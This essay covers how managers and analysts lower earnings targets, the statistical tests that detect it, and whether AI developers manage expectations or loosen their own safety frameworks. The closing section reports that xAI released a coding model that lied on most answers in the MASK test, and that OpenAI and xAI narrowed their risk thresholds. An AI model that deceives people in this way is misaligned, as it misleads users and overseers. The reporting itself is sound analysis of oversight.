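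In the first two rows, each unit held back costs the manager one unit of bonus now and lowers next year's target by half a unit. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if the manager values a unit of bonus next year more than twice as much as a unit now. That threshold is lower if the manager can move profit into the next year, for instance by delaying a sale, because the company keeps the profit. If the bonus for beating the target is a fixed amount, holding back is worthwhile when the manager expects a weaker second year, because a profit of 104 beats a target of 101 but misses one of 105.

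In Weitzman's model, the enterprise knows the rule for future targets in advance. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) considers a planner who can't commit to a rule and sets new terms after seeing the first year's output. The planner doesn't know at first whether the firm is highly productive. If the first year's output shows that it is, the planner will set second-year terms that leave it no surplus. A highly productive firm can avoid this by producing only what a less productive one would in the first year.

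In the 1983 version of the paper, Freixas and colleagues derived when a productive firm will hide its productivity by producing less. Hiding costs the firm some first-year profit but preserves some second-year profit, especially if low output convinces the planner that the firm is unproductive. When hiding costs little, every productive firm hides, and the planner learns nothing from the first year. When hiding costs more than the firm would gain even from a fully convinced planner, no firm hides. In between, productive firms hide some of the time, so low output is only partial evidence of low productivity.

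A planner who understands this still can't tell a weak firm from a productive one that is hiding its productivity. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a similar relationship run by short-term contracts and found that firms of different ability would often perform alike in the first period. The planner can, however, discourage hiding by paying a higher first-year bonus for output than would be best if there were no second year.

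Rising targets alone don't show that managers hold back. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) used nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019 and found that targets rose after good results. But managers who had done well found their next target easier, which is the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts. In the example, a target of 105 is no punishment for a manager who now expects to earn 120. The result was stronger where employers could make credible long-term commitments.

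Managers may also use their forecasts to limit the next target. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The association between current earnings surprises and the ex post bias*, studied 29,559 annual forecasts that companies issued alongside their latest results between 2001 and 2019. The new forecasts tended to be too low after companies beat expectations by more than two cents, and too high after they missed. A low forecast after a large beat might keep the manager's next bonus target from rising too far, but it could also be an honest mistake by a manager who thought the beat was a fluke. The bias was larger where fewer analysts followed the company and where lawsuits were less likely, which suggests that some of it was deliberate.

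### When lowering the bar should fail

Evaluators are harder to steer when they have their own information. In a version of Versano and Trueman's model, the manager relies on sources inside the company, the analyst relies on sources outside it, and the two don't talk privately. The manager then has no reason to bias the public forecast. But having information is not enough if evaluators have a reason to leave it out of their assessments. The analysts Berger and colleagues studied published low forecasts even though they knew profits would be higher. Feng and McVay found that analysts gave guidance too much weight, on average, only when their employers could win business from the company. Evaluators therefore also need to be able to displease the company without losing access or fees.

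Repeated dealings give an evaluator more chances to learn how far a company's forecasts usually fall short. They also give analysts a reason to protect next quarter's access to the company, and they make the ratchet effect possible, since a good result can lead to a harder target only if there is a later period. The return pattern that Johnson and colleagues found has persisted through many rounds of announcements, so repetition alone has not been enough to correct for the lowered bar. Repetition should help more when the evaluator can credibly promise not to raise the target after every good result. Freixas and colleagues showed that a planner always does at least as well with such a commitment as without it, but noted that planners can change their minds and that their successors may not feel bound.

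Investors also need to remember which managers misled them. Baginski and colleagues found that investors on average missed the bias in managers' forecasts at first and corrected for it over the next 60 days. They corrected much sooner when the manager had a history of biased forecasts, or when more of the company's shareholders were sophisticated investors. Keeping a separate record for each manager also protects the candid manager in the earlier example, because investors can take that manager's forecast of 95 at face value instead of reading it as 98.

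## How researchers detect a lowered earnings target

Investors can correct for a lowered forecast only if they can tell that someone lowered it. Researchers have looked for signs of this in published forecasts and profits, mainly using four tests. These examine how many companies narrowly beat the forecast, whether the forecast is lower than past results would predict, how it changed during the period, and who stood to gain.

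### Too many narrow beats

If nobody interferes with forecasts or profits, the number of companies should change smoothly with the size of the surprise, which is the difference between profit and forecast, so narrow misses should be about as common as narrow beats. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for sudden changes in the number of companies around zero profit and around the previous year's profit. They found unusually few small losses and small declines, and unusually many small profits and small increases. The same test works for surprises around zero, where profit equals the forecast.

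Researchers sort the results into narrow intervals and compare the count in one interval, *n*, with the counts on either side of it:

z = (n − average of the two neighbouring counts) ÷ standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. In a large sample, it is approximately √(*n* + (*a* + *b*)/4), where *a* and *b* are the two neighbouring counts. Chance rarely produces a z above 2 or below −2.

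Take an invented sample of 10,000 company-quarters, of which 5,700 have a surprise of three cents or less in either direction:

| Surprise in cents | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-quarters | 600 | 700 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |

The zero interval holds 1,200 company-quarters, 400 more than the average of its neighbours. The standard error is √(1,200 + 1,600 ÷ 4) = 40, so z is 10. The interval for misses of one cent holds only 600, while its neighbours average 950, so z is about −11. Something seems to have moved companies from just below the forecast to the forecast or just above it.

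But zero is also the most common surprise in this sample, and the peak of any distribution is higher than the points beside it. If the counts around zero were a symmetrical 900, 1,200 and 900, z would still be more than 7. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities*, therefore treat a high z at the peak as inconclusive. This problem is especially serious for surprises, because analysts try to predict actual profit and their errors naturally peak near zero.

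Degeorge and colleagues dealt with the peak by comparing its two sides. In the invented sample, the count halves one cent to the left of zero and falls by only a sixth one cent to the right. In the symmetrical version it falls by a quarter on both sides. They measured this difference in slope next to the peak, using logarithms of the counts, and compared it with the differences at ten points further out:

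τ = (difference beside the peak − average difference further out) ÷ standard deviation of the differences further out

For surprises in American quarterly earnings between 1974 and 1996, τ was 5.63. In similar data simulated without interference, τ exceeded 2 less than 5 percent of the time. The median surprise was zero while the mean was a miss of more than 5 cents a share, so companies usually met or slightly beat the forecast and occasionally fell far short of it. The break at the forecast appeared only among companies that were profitable and had at least matched the previous year's profit, which suggests that managers cared less about the forecast than about the other two thresholds.

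A break at zero surprise could come from companies lowering the forecast or raising the profit. When the target was the previous year's profit, Degeorge and colleagues could look for signs that companies had reached it by shifting future profit into the current year. Companies that had just matched the previous year went on to increase their annual profit by a median of 8 cents a share, compared with 13 cents for companies that had just missed. They did not run this test on forecasts, because the next forecast changes with the company's performance and with what its executives say.

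The test can also miss a lowered target. If every manager talked the forecast down by three cents, the whole distribution would move three cents to the right and remain smooth. A break appears only if managers are more likely to talk the forecast down, or talk it down further, when their company would otherwise fall just short.

### Breaks that come from the researcher's choices

Durtschi and Easton (2005, 2009) argued that the break at zero profit came from the way researchers prepared their data. To compare companies of different sizes, researchers often scale profit by dividing it by the share price or the company's market value. Companies that make losses tend to have lower share prices, so scaling moves small losses further from zero than small profits. A loss of one cent on a two-dollar share is 0.5 percent of the price, while a profit of one cent on a ten-dollar share is 0.1 percent.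 This can leave a gap just below zero even if no manager has adjusted profits. Dropping companies that lack a share price could have the same effect if more of them have small losses than small profits.

Degeorge and colleagues had already noticed another problem with scaling profits by share price. Companies report profit per share in whole cents, so a fair number report exactly zero. Zero divided by any price is still zero, but one cent divided by different prices gives different values, which creates an artificial spike at zero. The researchers avoided this by leaving profits in cents and dropping the tenths of the sample with the lowest and highest share prices.

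Durtschi and Easton found no break when they grouped profits in plain dollars into $100,000 intervals. Burgstahler and Chuk replied that no single width suits every company. An interval should be roughly as wide as the profit a company can reasonably shift. Most companies in a much wider interval were never close enough to zero to bother shifting profits, while much narrower intervals spread the missing losses across several of them.

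Durtschi and Easton divided American companies from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by market value. The median company was worth $7.5 million in the smallest group and almost $2 billion in the largest. The $100,000 interval produced a clear break only in the second group, where it was about the right width. Combining all the groups hid this break because the smallest companies supplied most of the results near zero. With widths from $20,000 for the smallest companies to $2.5 million for the largest, the break was statistically significant in all four groups, although in the smallest group it coincided with the peak.

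This reply shows that the break can appear without scaling, but also that the result depends heavily on the interval width, which the researcher chooses. Burgstahler and Chuk based their width on earlier studies and on the size of error that auditors tolerate, which is better than choosing a width because it produces a break. A finding that holds over a range of plausible widths is even more convincing.

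Researchers usually measure earnings surprises in whole cents, so the objection to scaling is weaker for them. Durtschi and Easton objected to the evidence from surprises for a different reason. Forecasts that are too high tend to be wrong by more than forecasts that are too low, so misses spread over a wide range while beats bunch near zero. Narrow beats will therefore outnumber narrow misses even if no company aimed for a narrow beat.

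### Analysts who lower the forecast themselves

*Analyst information precision and small earnings surprises* (Bissessur and Veenman, 2016) offers an explanation for this bunching that doesn't require accounting tricks. Suppose an analyst expects a profit of 20 cents but publishes a forecast of 18 to please the managers. If profit is sure to be between 18 and 22 cents, the company is certain to meet or beat the forecast. If profit could be anything from 0 to 40 cents, with every value equally likely, the chance is only 55 percent. A much lower forecast would raise that chance but also increase the expected error. Deliberate pessimism therefore produces narrow beats mainly at companies whose profits are easy to predict.

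Researchers examined 118,730 company-quarters from 1993 to 2013, using disagreement among analysts as a measure of uncertainty. Average disagreement was about 50 percent higher before misses of one or two cents than before beats of the same size. The probability of meeting the forecast exactly or beating it by one cent rose from 14 percent at the upper quartile of disagreement to 35 percent at the lower quartile.

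Part of that increase is automatic, since all surprises are smaller when profits are easy to predict. But predictability alone doesn't explain why narrow beats should outnumber narrow misses, so comparing the two gives better evidence of deliberate pessimism. Disagreement among analysts is an imperfect measure of uncertainty, because they can all agree and still be unsure.

If Bissessur and Veenman are right, many narrow earnings beats reflect a lowered target, but researchers can't tell from the distribution of earnings surprises whether the company asked the analyst to lower it.

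### Whether the break at zero profit has faded

Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the break at zero in annual American earnings data vanished soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 and had not returned. Congress passed the act after a series of accounting scandals. It created a board to oversee auditors, restricted the consulting work they could do for companies they audit, and required companies to report on their internal controls. Burgstahler and Chuk count the disappearance as evidence against Durtschi and Easton's view that the break came from how researchers scaled and selected their data. Researchers went on making the same choices, so the break should have stayed if those choices had created it.

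The timing may be partly a coincidence. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, point out that many internet companies with no revenue and high market values went public around 2000. A loss divided by a very high market value is close to zero, so these companies could have filled the gap below zero even if older companies behaved as before.

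The break in quarterly profits faded more slowly. Auditors have to examine American companies' annual accounts but not their quarterly ones, so the law should have restrained managers less during the year. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) uses 829,664 company-quarters from 1980 to 2020. The z for small quarterly profits fell from 28 before the law to 11 after it, and the break lasted until 2013, then largely disappeared. The difference between quarterly and annual results fits the idea that auditors matter, but the law can't easily explain a disappearance eleven years later.

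Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found that the break remained in Europe, which adopted its own audit rules in 2006. American annual and quarterly results also still had a break around analysts' forecasts after 2002. Managers may therefore have come to care less about avoiding a small loss while still caring about the forecast. It is also easier to lower a forecast than to get a false profit past an auditor.

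### Predicting the forecast

A different approach is to estimate what the forecast would have been without guidance. Matsumoto (2002), in *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings Surprises*, did this with earlier profits and share returns:

expected forecast = profit in the same quarter last year + share price × (a + b × latest change in profit + c × share return)

The latest change in profit is the previous quarter's profit minus the profit of the same quarter a year before, divided by the share price. The share return is how much better or worse the shares have done than the market over roughly the past year. It reflects news that investors already know but that does not yet appear in the accounts. Matsumoto estimated a, b and c from companies in the same industry one year earlier.

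Suppose a company earned 90 cents a share in this quarter last year, and its share price is $20, or 2,000 cents. Last quarter's profit was 8 cents higher than a year before, which is 0.004 of the price, and the shares have beaten the market by 10 percent. If a is 0.0005, b is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the expected forecast is

90 + 2,000 × (0.0005 + 0.002 + 0.001) = 97 cents

If the analysts' actual final forecast is 92 cents, it is 5 cents lower than expected, and the test classifies the company as having guided analysts down.

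This method doesn't need an opening forecast, so it can detect guidance that managers gave before any analyst had published a number. But it can't distinguish guidance from other information that analysts have and the formula omits. The company in the example may have lost a customer last week, which would make 92 the right forecast. Some forecasts will always be lower than the formula predicts and others higher, so roughly half of all companies could show a shortfall even if no manager ever spoke to an analyst.

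If a company's public warning lowers its share price while researchers are still measuring the return, the warning also lowers the expected forecast, and the company's shortfall looks smaller than it should. The test may therefore work better for private hints than for public guidance.

Shortfalls are informative when they are more common in one group of companies than in another. Matsumoto found that companies were more likely to meet or beat forecasts if they had more short-term institutional shareholders or depended more on the confidence of customers, employees and suppliers. Further tests suggested that companies both raised profits and guided forecasts down. McVay and colleagues made the same kind of comparison when they looked for guidance before companies narrowly beat forecasts.

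### Following a forecast from start to finish

The path test looks for the walk-down itself. It counts a case as suspicious if

opening forecast > actual profit ≥ final forecast

If a company earns a profit of 95, a forecast that falls from 100 to 92 meets this condition, but one that falls from 100 to 96 does not. The size of the cut does not matter, so a cut from 96 to 94 counts equally.

Most studies apply the test to the consensus forecast, which can change because different analysts contribute to it. Jensen, Plumlee and Yohn (2022), in *Understanding Analyst Behavior*, instead compared each analyst's first and last forecasts of a company's annual profit. Their main sample has 182,712 pairs of forecasts from 2002 to 2017.

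| First forecast → last forecast, relative to actual profit | Individual analysts | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Too high → too low | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| Too high → too high | 24.5% | 26.7% |
| Too low → too low | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Too low → too high | 12.3% | 10.8% |

Jensen and colleagues note that walk-downs, the forecasts that start too high and end too low, make up less than the quarter expected if all four paths were equally likely. Equal likelihood is a poor benchmark, because an analyst who learns nothing during the year never goes from too high to too low or the reverse. Separating the forecasts by where they started is more useful. Of those that started too high, 49 percent ended too low, about what honest learning would produce if final errors were equally common in both directions. Of those that started too low, only 24 percent ended too high.

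The imbalance therefore lies mostly in forecasts that started low and stayed there. The same pattern appears among forecasts that ended close to the actual profit. Those that started high ended just above it about as often as just below, although those that started only a little too high ended just below slightly more often. Those that started low ended just below it much more often. An analyst can give a company a beatable target by raising a low forecast a little less than the news justifies, and the path test will not count it.

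Public guidance did not seem to produce the walk-downs either. They occurred in 22.9 percent of cases when managers issued guidance during the year and 24.1 percent when they did not. Cotter and colleagues, who looked at revisions in the days after guidance, had found that it led to beatable forecasts. Timing may explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues start with the analyst's first forecast after the previous year's results, and companies often publish guidance together with those results. A manager who talks expectations down then lowers the first forecast, so the path of forecasts starts low. First forecasts were indeed more often too low in years with guidance.

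The economy can also change how forecasts move over time. Analysts who underestimate a recovery will start too low whatever managers tell them. In 2010, only 15 percent of individual forecasts went from too high to too low, compared with 32 percent in 2017.

Some profits are harder to forecast than others. Bradshaw, Lee and Peterson (2016), whose work Jensen and colleagues discuss, suggest that walk-downs reflect this difficulty as well as strategy. Analysts who know little about a company early in the year can be more optimistic than they can be once later news arrives. This could explain large cuts in forecasts without any guidance from the company. It explains less well why forecasts would end slightly too low rather than slightly too high. A fair path test has to compare companies whose profits are about equally hard to predict.

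### Looking for whoever gains

Each of these patterns could have an innocent cause, but most innocent causes should operate whether or not anyone profits. Researchers therefore compare

share of suspicious cases where someone gains − share of suspicious cases where nobody does

Richardson and colleagues used this comparison to link walk-downs to insiders' later share sales. Its weakness is that people with something to gain are not spread evenly across companies.

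Suppose that 60 percent of companies with predictable profits narrowly beat their forecasts, compared with 30 percent of companies with unpredictable profits, and that incentives have no effect. If 80 percent of the managers who gain from beating a forecast work at predictable companies, 54 percent of that group will narrowly beat their forecasts. If only 20 percent of the other managers work at predictable companies, 36 percent of them will. A test comparing the two groups would then show an 18-point difference caused entirely by how predictable their companies' profits are.

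Bissessur and Veenman found a problem of this kind in actual data. On several measures of how hard it is for a company to manage its earnings, more constrained companies had fewer narrow beats, as expected if narrow beats come from managed earnings. But analysts also disagreed more about these companies, and once the researchers controlled for that disagreement, most of the relationships between the constraints and narrow beats disappeared.

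A better comparison varies the incentive and keeps almost everything else the same. Jacob and Jorgensen (2007), cited by Burgstahler and Chuk, compared profits for a company's official financial year with profits for other periods of four consecutive quarters. Managers' pay and reputation depend mostly on the official year. Because the companies and accounting are the same, scaling and selection should affect both kinds of period in the same way, but the break appeared only in profits for the official year. Fewer such comparisons are possible with forecasts, because analysts don't usually forecast profits for periods when little is at stake.

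The incentive test also needs companies where nobody gains from beating the forecast, to compare against. If nearly all managers benefit, nearly all may lower the forecast, and the difference between groups will be small even though the practice is widespread.

### Why the tests cannot convict a company

A break in the distribution can show that some companies, or their analysts, acted to avoid narrow misses, but as Burgstahler and Chuk point out, it doesn't identify which ones. In the invented sample, 1,200 company-quarters met the forecast exactly, compared with the 800 expected under the test. Even if interference caused the whole excess, two-thirds of those company-quarters would have met the forecast exactly anyway. Researchers still often class companies as suspect because they met the forecast or beat it by a cent.

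The same label misses many companies that did manipulate their earnings. Badertscher and colleagues (2012), whom Bissessur and Veenman quote, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts. In roughly 55 percent of the cases where they judged that managers had manipulated earnings for their own ends, the company neither met the forecast exactly nor beat it by one cent. Managers who are unsure of the final profit will aim above the target to be safe, and some will still fall short.

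A company's long streak of meeting or beating forecasts is stronger evidence of a lowered target than a single quarter, but weaker than it looks. If a typical company meets or beats its forecast 70 percent of the time and quarters are independent, the chance of doing so twelve times in a row is 1.4 percent. Among 5,000 companies, about 69 would manage it by luck. Companies whose analysts habitually forecast too low would do so more often, whether or not managers encouraged the low forecasts.

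To show that a particular manager lowered a forecast on purpose, an investigator needs evidence of what the manager expected and what the manager told analysts. Degeorge and colleagues recount a 1997 *Fortune* story about a meeting between Microsoft's executives and financial analysts. Bill Gates and the chief financial officer described the company's future as bleak, then congratulated each other after seeing that they had lowered the analysts' expectations. If the story is accurate, it is better evidence that Microsoft lowered expectations on purpose than any number of quarters in which the company narrowly beat forecasts, but it is not evidence about other companies.

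## What AI developers tell others to expect

When Microsoft's executives talked down their prospects, analysts had a published forecast to lower. New AI models have no consensus forecast, but people still form expectations of them, partly from what developers say. The argument that AI developers also talk expectations down rests on four premises:

1. People judge a new model partly by comparing it with what they expected.
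2. Developers can change what people expect.
3. People don't fully correct for a developer's interest in low expectations.
4. A developer gains more by beating a low expectation than it loses by seeming weaker until then.

If all four premises hold, developers have a motive, but this doesn't show that any of them acted on it. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because a developer that is raising money, hiring and selling usually does better when people expect a lot of it.

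### Models that arrive with a reputation

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and suggested that it might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Six days later, Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, compared the model with OpenAI's bold claims and found it capable, but with many of the usual weaknesses. Those weaknesses might have attracted less notice if OpenAI had presented the model as a routine upgrade.

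Google, by contrast, faced low expectations. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's Gemini models were finished and that Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds them, was no longer a leading one. By late November the laboratory had released four Gemini 4 models and was back at the top of AI rankings. In *DeepMind: Our AI Models Are Developing Themselves*, a *Financial Times* interview with the laboratory's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Stephen Morris (2026) reported that researchers had put up the SemiAnalysis report at their desks as motivation and now wanted it withdrawn. The low expectations made the recovery more striking, but Google hadn't created them.

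These cases make the first premise plausible, but they don't measure the reward. Bartov and colleagues were able to compare companies that had the same total news but different surprises. Nobody seems to have made that comparison for AI models.

### Playing a model down before release

A developer can know more about a model before its release than a company manager knows about a quarter's results before the quarter ends. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. In January 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the newsletter StrictlyVC that people who believed the rumours about GPT-4 were "begging to be disappointed and they will be". OpenAI released the model that March, and many reviewers were impressed. In January 2025, amid rumours that OpenAI was about to release AGI, Altman wrote on X that it had not built AGI and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

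Both remarks are downward guidance, and both corrected exaggerated rumours. Altman had had months to learn what GPT-4 could do. His remark was expectations management if he privately expected people to be delighted rather than disappointed, but nothing he has said in public settles which he expected.

Outsiders also have evidence that a developer can't easily explain away. Before Gemini 4 came out, the forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Google's best models were about 15 points behind the leaders on one performance index, but that two earlier Gemini models had ranked first on it at launch. It gave Gemini 4 about a 90 percent chance of being generally available by the end of 2027. Google began releasing the models more than a year before that deadline. One correct forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, but a public record of such forecasts would show what people expected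 before a developer's last remarks.

### Which way people discount

Investors who know that managers like low targets should adjust a forecast upwards. People who follow AI more often suspect developers of exaggerating, and adjust downwards. Suppose a developer expects a model to score 70 on a test, and readers take 10 points off any forecast. A candid forecast of 70 leaves them expecting 60, and a forecast lowered to 65 leaves them expecting 55. This discount makes the lowered forecast even easier to beat, but it also makes the developer look weaker until the model is tested. The developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate so that readers end up expecting the right score.

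Other readers add to what developers say. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) cites a check of eight viral claims about Kavukcuoglu's interview, only three of which matched the published text. Some posts said DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI. It seems safe to say that people adjust poorly for developers' claims, but not that they leave expectations too low on average, as the third premise requires.

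### Why developers usually talk expectations up

A company that guides analysts down has to accept a low forecast for a few weeks. An AI developer that seems to be falling behind can lose customers, recruits and investors in that time, and some won't return when the model turns out well. Developers' public statements mostly reflect this risk. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, introduced the first Gemini 4 model as "our next era of frontier intelligence", and he told Morris that he was completely certain Google would define the frontier. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, notes that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, while Brockman gave his personal opinion that "we're there". This gives a company much of the excitement of such a claim without an official statement that it might later have to defend.

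A walk-down begins with high expectations, so the objection, though strong against the idea that developers are always pessimistic, doesn't rule one out. A developer could promise AGI within a few years while it raises money, and then play down the model due next month. Statements made shortly before a release are therefore the ones to examine, and those about Astra raised expectations. Horne cites a TechCrunch report from two days before the launch that described the coming model as very good at breaking into computer systems, and adds that OpenAI was talking up the model's ability to use computers and browsers.

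Few of these statements can be scored, because few name both a quantity and a date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but he didn't say whose code. At Google, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April 2026 to 91 percent in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Heavy involvement in a change is not quite the same as writing the code, but by this rough measure Google reached Amodei's figure a year after the latest date he gave. A developer that wanted an easy target would have predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

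There is better evidence of AI developers raising expectations than lowering them, though that evidence depends on which remarks journalists chose to report. A few executives have lowered expectations shortly before a release, but nobody has shown that developers do this systematically.

### Altman's retreat on timelines

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman lowered a different expectation, saying that the economy had more inertia than he had thought and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Wright (2026), in *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time*, describes the remarks as backtracking in the face of public hostility to data centres and high costs for customers. Altman attributed the inertia to people buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He compared them to customers who kept visiting Blockbuster's video shops after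 Netflix had started posting DVDs.

He was talking about how fast people adopt AI, and conceded nothing about what the models can do. Eleven days after the interview appeared, Brockman told reporters that AGI might have arrived. OpenAI's executives had lowered expectations for adoption and raised them for capability, which is consistent if the models improve faster than customers change their habits.

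The remarks are guidance, since slower adoption means OpenAI should expect less near-term revenue than earlier optimism implied. They may also be candid, since Altman admitted an error that embarrasses him and gave a reason that outsiders can check against sales and usage surveys. Wright nevertheless calls them "a camouflaged sales pitch", because Altman had argued a year earlier, in the blog post *The Gentle Singularity*, that superintelligence would arrive gradually enough for people to adjust. On this reading, talk of slow adoption is meant to reassure a nervous public. Altman did say that the delay would make the transition smoother and that he was grateful for it.

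A motive to lower a financial target is harder to establish. OpenAI had already filed in June to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position might want investors to expect revenue it could comfortably exceed. But it would also want a high share price, which slow adoption doesn't support. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that by mid-September Altman was calling a stock-market debut "ill-advised". OpenAI's internal revenue forecasts from August would be the best evidence of his motive. If they were much higher than his remarks implied, he was managing expectations, but if they had fallen too, he was reporting a change of mind.

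### Two accounts of Google's progress

A developer's message can also change with its audience. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and finds that AI is automating some parts of the research while humans remain involved. Both findings appear in the chapter on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer keep an AI system in check. According to The News International's account of the report, about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

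In late November Kavukcuoglu emphasized something different to Morris, crediting AI's contribution to its own development for the recent leap in capability and the faster releases. The News International reports that he called it a major factor.

Each account suits its likely readers. People read a safety report to learn whether a model is approaching a dangerous threshold, and AI that speeds up its own development would be a reason for concern. Investors have reason to welcome the same news because it makes spending on AI look more worthwhile. In October they had reduced the value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, by about half a trillion dollars in one day because they doubted its plan to spend $205 billion on AI during the year.

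A good innocent explanation is that AI can contribute a great deal to research without speeding up overall progress. Suppose that each improvement now takes 25 percent more work, and that AI makes researchers 25 percent more productive. Progress would continue at its old pace, but without AI it would have slowed by a fifth. It would then be true both that progress had not accelerated and that AI was a major factor in the gains.

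In the interview, Kavukcuoglu told Morris that nothing had changed overnight and that the laboratory had chosen the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, so he did not give AI all the credit. Faisal points out that the published interview does not quote Kavukcuoglu using the term "recursive self-improvement", which refers to AI that helps to build its successors. Ten days earlier, on DeepMind's own podcast, Kavukcuoglu had said that AI agents controlled part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini. But he also said that a full cycle without human help was still far off, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). Three of the four Gemini 4 models came out after Argon, so the evidence may have changed.

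Google could test the innocent explanation by estimating how much slower its progress would have been without AI, but it has published no such estimate. Faisal mentions one narrower measurement from 2025, when Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve made a key part of Gemini's software 23 percent faster and cut total training time by about 1 percent. The gain was real but small, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

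Developers sometimes acknowledge AI's contribution to their progress even when doing so could put them over a dangerous-capability threshold. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. Anthropic has also told prospective investors that it has met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Google may simply have had less acceleration to report.

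### When a developer sells shares to the public

Stock-market listings make AI developers more like the companies that accounting researchers study. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026), the two companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, released flagship models and filed for initial public offerings within a fortnight in June 2026. Randall reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion by September.

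Before it sells shares, a company wants investors to expect a lot, because their expectations set the price. It also has legal reasons to disclose risks. American law shields many corporate forecasts from shareholder lawsuits if the company attaches proper warnings, but this protection does not cover initial public offerings. According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic's registration statement contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". In the same filing, Anthropic promotes AI's ability to "improve how humans live", according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026). The warnings are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is lowering expectations, since a company could believe all of them, include them on its lawyers'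 advice, and still want investors to be enthusiastic.

After the sale, the incentives look more like those behind a walk-down. The company reports results every quarter, and analysts publish revenue and profit forecasts that it can beat or miss by a known amount. Insiders usually have to wait some months before they can sell, so they have a reason to care about the share price on particular dates. The banks that handle a share sale often employ analysts who will later cover the company. Feng and McVay found that analysts gave guidance too much weight when their employers stood to win business, and AI developers have a lot of business to offer. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic kept the bankers working on its offering away from OpenAI work for six months.

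A developer could lower these revenue and profit targets while still boasting about its models. The targets could also affect decisions about safety. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain intact after a missed revenue target. If analysts expect $10 billion in a quarter and delaying a model would reduce revenue from $11 billion to $10.2 billion, the company can delay it and still beat the forecast. If they expect $10.8 billion, the same delay causes a miss. A cautious revenue forecast may therefore serve the managers' interest in an easy target and also leave them room to hold back a model they think unsafe.

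## Risk thresholds that developers write and revise

A developer that delays a model on safety grounds usually does so under its own safety framework. The developer writes the capability thresholds, the safeguards they trigger and the rules for changing both.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, left nearly every step to the company. Anthropic chose the thresholds and the safeguards, and its staff wrote up the test results. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below a threshold and, if not, whether the safeguards were good enough. They also proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself to account.

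### Four ways to raise a ceiling

A developer can loosen a risk threshold by narrowing its definition of the danger. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The previous version had set the "Critical" threshold for persuasion at a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but he did not accept that this excuses OpenAI from testing for it.

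Developers can get the same effect by reading the existing wording narrowly. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives two examples collected by the Midas Project, a group that tracks these policies. In August 2025 the developer xAI barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity, without all the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that critics thought the rating required. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It admitted it had no robust way to measure that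 ability.

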